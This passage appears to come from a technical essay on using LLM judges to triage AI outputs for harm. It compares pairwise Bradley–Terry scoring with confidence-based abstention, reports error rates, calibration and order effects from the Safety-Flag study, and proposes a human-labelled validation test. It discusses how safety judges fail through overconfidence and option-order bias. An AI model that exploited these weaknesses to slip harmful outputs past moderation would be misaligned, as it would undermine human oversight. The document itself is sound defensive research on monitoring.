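About 200 labels were enough to get most of the benefit, provided the labels were correct. Randomly flipping 5% of them cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts that could stand without human review on one dataset from 25% to 6%. With 20% flipped, almost no verdicts from any judge could stand. Labeling errors therefore send more cases to human reviewers, which is the safer outcome, but if two competent people often disagree about borderline harm, the method may not automate any decisions.

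SCOPE limits wrong verdicts by the judge, but a safety team cares about wrong decisions, so it could apply the same error budget to the outputs that triage passes. If the target is 1% harmful outputs among them, each harmless output in the labelled sample adds 0.01 toward a required total of 1. The team therefore needs at least 100 labelled passes if none is harmful, and roughly 100 more for each harmful one it finds.

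### The rival design: absolute ratings with abstention

Choosing cases for human review doesn't require comparisons. A judge can label each output on its own, report its confidence, and leave the doubtful ones to people. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this design on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Six general language models either flagged each item or left it alone, and Hu measured their confidence by the probabilities they assigned to the two options.

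Sending the least confident half of the items to a person had this effect on the rest:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Qwen's errors fell by two thirds with one call per item. Bradley–Terry triage has to improve on that result, and it uses perhaps a hundred times as many calls. OLMo's errors fell much less because it was often confident when it was wrong.

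All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected most of this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant and is unrelated to sampling temperature. The calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but the order of the items by confidence stayed the same, so the same items would go to reviewers. Calibration therefore helps with choosing a cutoff but not with finding the mistakes.

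Absolute flags also have order effects. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma and OLMo switched between mostly flagging too much and mostly flagging too little in four of the six model-benchmark combinations.

Hu compares models by their expected cost per item,

$$R = (1-\pi)\,FA + \pi\,\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where π is the share of harmful items, FA is the share of benign items that the model flags, Miss is the share of harmful items that it doesn't flag, and λ is again the cost of a miss. OLMo flags 9.8% of benign items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flags 18.6% and misses 8.7%. Hu concludes that OLMo is the better choice when at most 5% of items are harmful, unless misses are costly. But the comparison leaves out a third option, which is to flag nothing:

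| With 5% harmful items | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flag nothing | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With these error rates, OLMo never has the lowest loss of the three options, whatever the prevalence and the weight given to a miss. Whenever it beats Qwen, having no moderation at all gives an even lower loss. A safety team that tests different error weights for its own triage rule should include "pass everything" and "review everything" in the table.

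Safety-Flag doesn't show how well confidence predicts errors in borderline cases, because its items aren't borderline. For ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minority groups, Hu kept statements that people had rated 1, 2, 4 or 5 for toxicity and removed those rated 3. Confidence might predict errors much less well among the statements rated 3.

### A validation test

Nobody appears to have compared the two designs on borderline safety cases. The comparison isn't especially difficult, and a safety team should run something like it before relying on either design.

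The team should collect human labels near the threshold, because the judge's scores can't replace them. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that without human labels, a judge's scores generally don't determine the true scores of the models it grades, even with unlimited data. At least two reviewers should label each output without seeing its score or each other's answer. The team should include outputs that are borderline under either design, since a sample chosen by one design's scores would leave out those that are borderline only under the other. It also needs a random sample of the outputs that both designs would pass, because these contain the undetected misses. If 300 such outputs contain no miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

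*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning a judge on labels that aren't also used to correct its results, and always reporting the judge's agreement with people alongside its scores. It also suggests not using a judge if its squared correlation with the human raters is below 0.2. Triage would use one set of labels to set the threshold and the cutoffs for review, and a separate set to test them.

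The judge needs to see each pair of outputs in both orders and with varied wording. The comparisons also need to include closed loops (A against B, B against C, and C against A), so that the team can check the residuals and look for persistent cycles. If many outputs near the threshold fail these checks, the intervals around their scores are not very informative, and the team can stop at this step.

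A team that tests a hundred pairwise comparisons against absolute ratings should give the ratings the budget of a hundred calls, not one. It could spend that money on a much stronger judge, a detailed rubric, or several judges and prompt wordings. It should also recalibrate the ratings on the same labels that it uses to set the Bradley–Terry threshold.

To compare the two designs' decisions, the team sends the same number of outputs to human reviewers under each, say 20%. It then counts the misses and false alarms among the rest, and weights them by how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful outputs are in real traffic.

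A few hundred labels should be enough to detect a useful difference. Suppose the two designs make different decisions on 80 of 400 outputs, and the comparisons are right on 50 of those 80 and the absolute ratings on the other 30. The difference is 2.2 standard errors, which is fair evidence that the comparisons are more accurate. With 100 outputs and the same proportions, it would be 1.1. If the two designs perform equally well, the team should use absolute ratings, which are simpler and can grade a new output without anchors.
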